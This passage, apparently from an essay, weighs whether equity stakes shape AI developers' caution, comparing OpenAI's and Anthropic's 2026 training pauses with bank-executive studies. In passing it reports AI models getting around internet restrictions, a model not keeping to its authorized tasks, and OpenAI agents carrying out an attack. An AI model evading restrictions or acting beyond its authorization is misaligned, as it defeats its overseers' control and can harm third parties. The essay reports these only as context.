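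Anthropic was less consistent. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In mid-August, while OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of that month, it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

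The delay Amodei revealed in November was to pretraining, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic postponed this stage by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says no incident prompted it. Smaller research projects continued, and more than a hundred employees were moving from other work to safety and related teams.

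| Step | The company's reason | Other reasons it may have had |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training in August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking abilities | Public and official scrutiny after the attack |
| OpenAI stops training its best models in September | A model got around internet restrictions | It could not continue safely without fixing the flaw |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not keep to its authorized tasks | Business customers would not want such a model |
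| Anthropic delays pretraining | A higher standard of security and alignment | Protecting a valuable model from theft, and its reputation with investors |

These steps suggest that AI companies do not always put speed first. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a planned product, and Anthropic gave up time that its chief executive, Amodei, considers valuable. Amodei also says that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back its model Mythos from February to June. The bank studies contain little evidence of such restraint, even at banks whose executives had sold shares early.

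The cost of the delay is hard to measure, though. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training resumes. The company also decides when its safeguards are good enough. Meanwhile, it released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models ten days before its shares began trading. The prospectus gives the delay some credibility, because a false statement there could expose the company to lawsuits. It does not show how long the delay would have lasted if a rival had moved ahead.

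Employees and other safety specialists also called for restraint. After the Hugging Face attack, their public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, called for countries to coordinate the pace of AI development. Employees with equity who signed it were not simply trying to make their companies' value grow as fast as possible. But a slowdown for everyone would leave each company in roughly the same position relative to its rivals, so signing cost a shareholder much less than asking their own company to stop alone. Some signatories may have had no equity.

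None of this isolates the effect of owning shares. In August, Altman, who had no reported equity in OpenAI, presided over a pause, while Amodei's company, Anthropic, said it did not need one. That comparison alone would suggest that stakes make leaders bolder. By November, Anthropic was delaying its own training and OpenAI was releasing new models, which would suggest the opposite. The companies also faced different events. In August, OpenAI's agents had just carried out a well-known attack, and a legal nonprofit sued the company over it in September. Both companies had public offerings in view, and their staff held equity throughout.

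Founders' beliefs further complicate the comparison. Anthropic's founders held strong views about the dangers of AI when they started the company, and they own large stakes because they started it. If they are more careful than others, the reason may be those views and not their shares. The studies of bank chief executives had the same problem, but they covered 95 banks. There are only a handful of AI developers to compare, and each has its own form of ownership.

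In a better test, something other than a person's own choices would change how much he stands to lose, as the marriage laws did in New England. Anthropic's staggered lock-up might allow a small test of this kind, because some employees can sell large parts of their holdings months before others, partly because of how many shares they own. If researchers could obtain the data, they could compare the groups to see whether people raise more safety objections, or leave more often, once they are free to sell. But the groups would still differ in how many shares they own, and objections inside a company seldom become public. The study would also cover only employees who report dangers, and not the founders, who have the most control over what the company builds.
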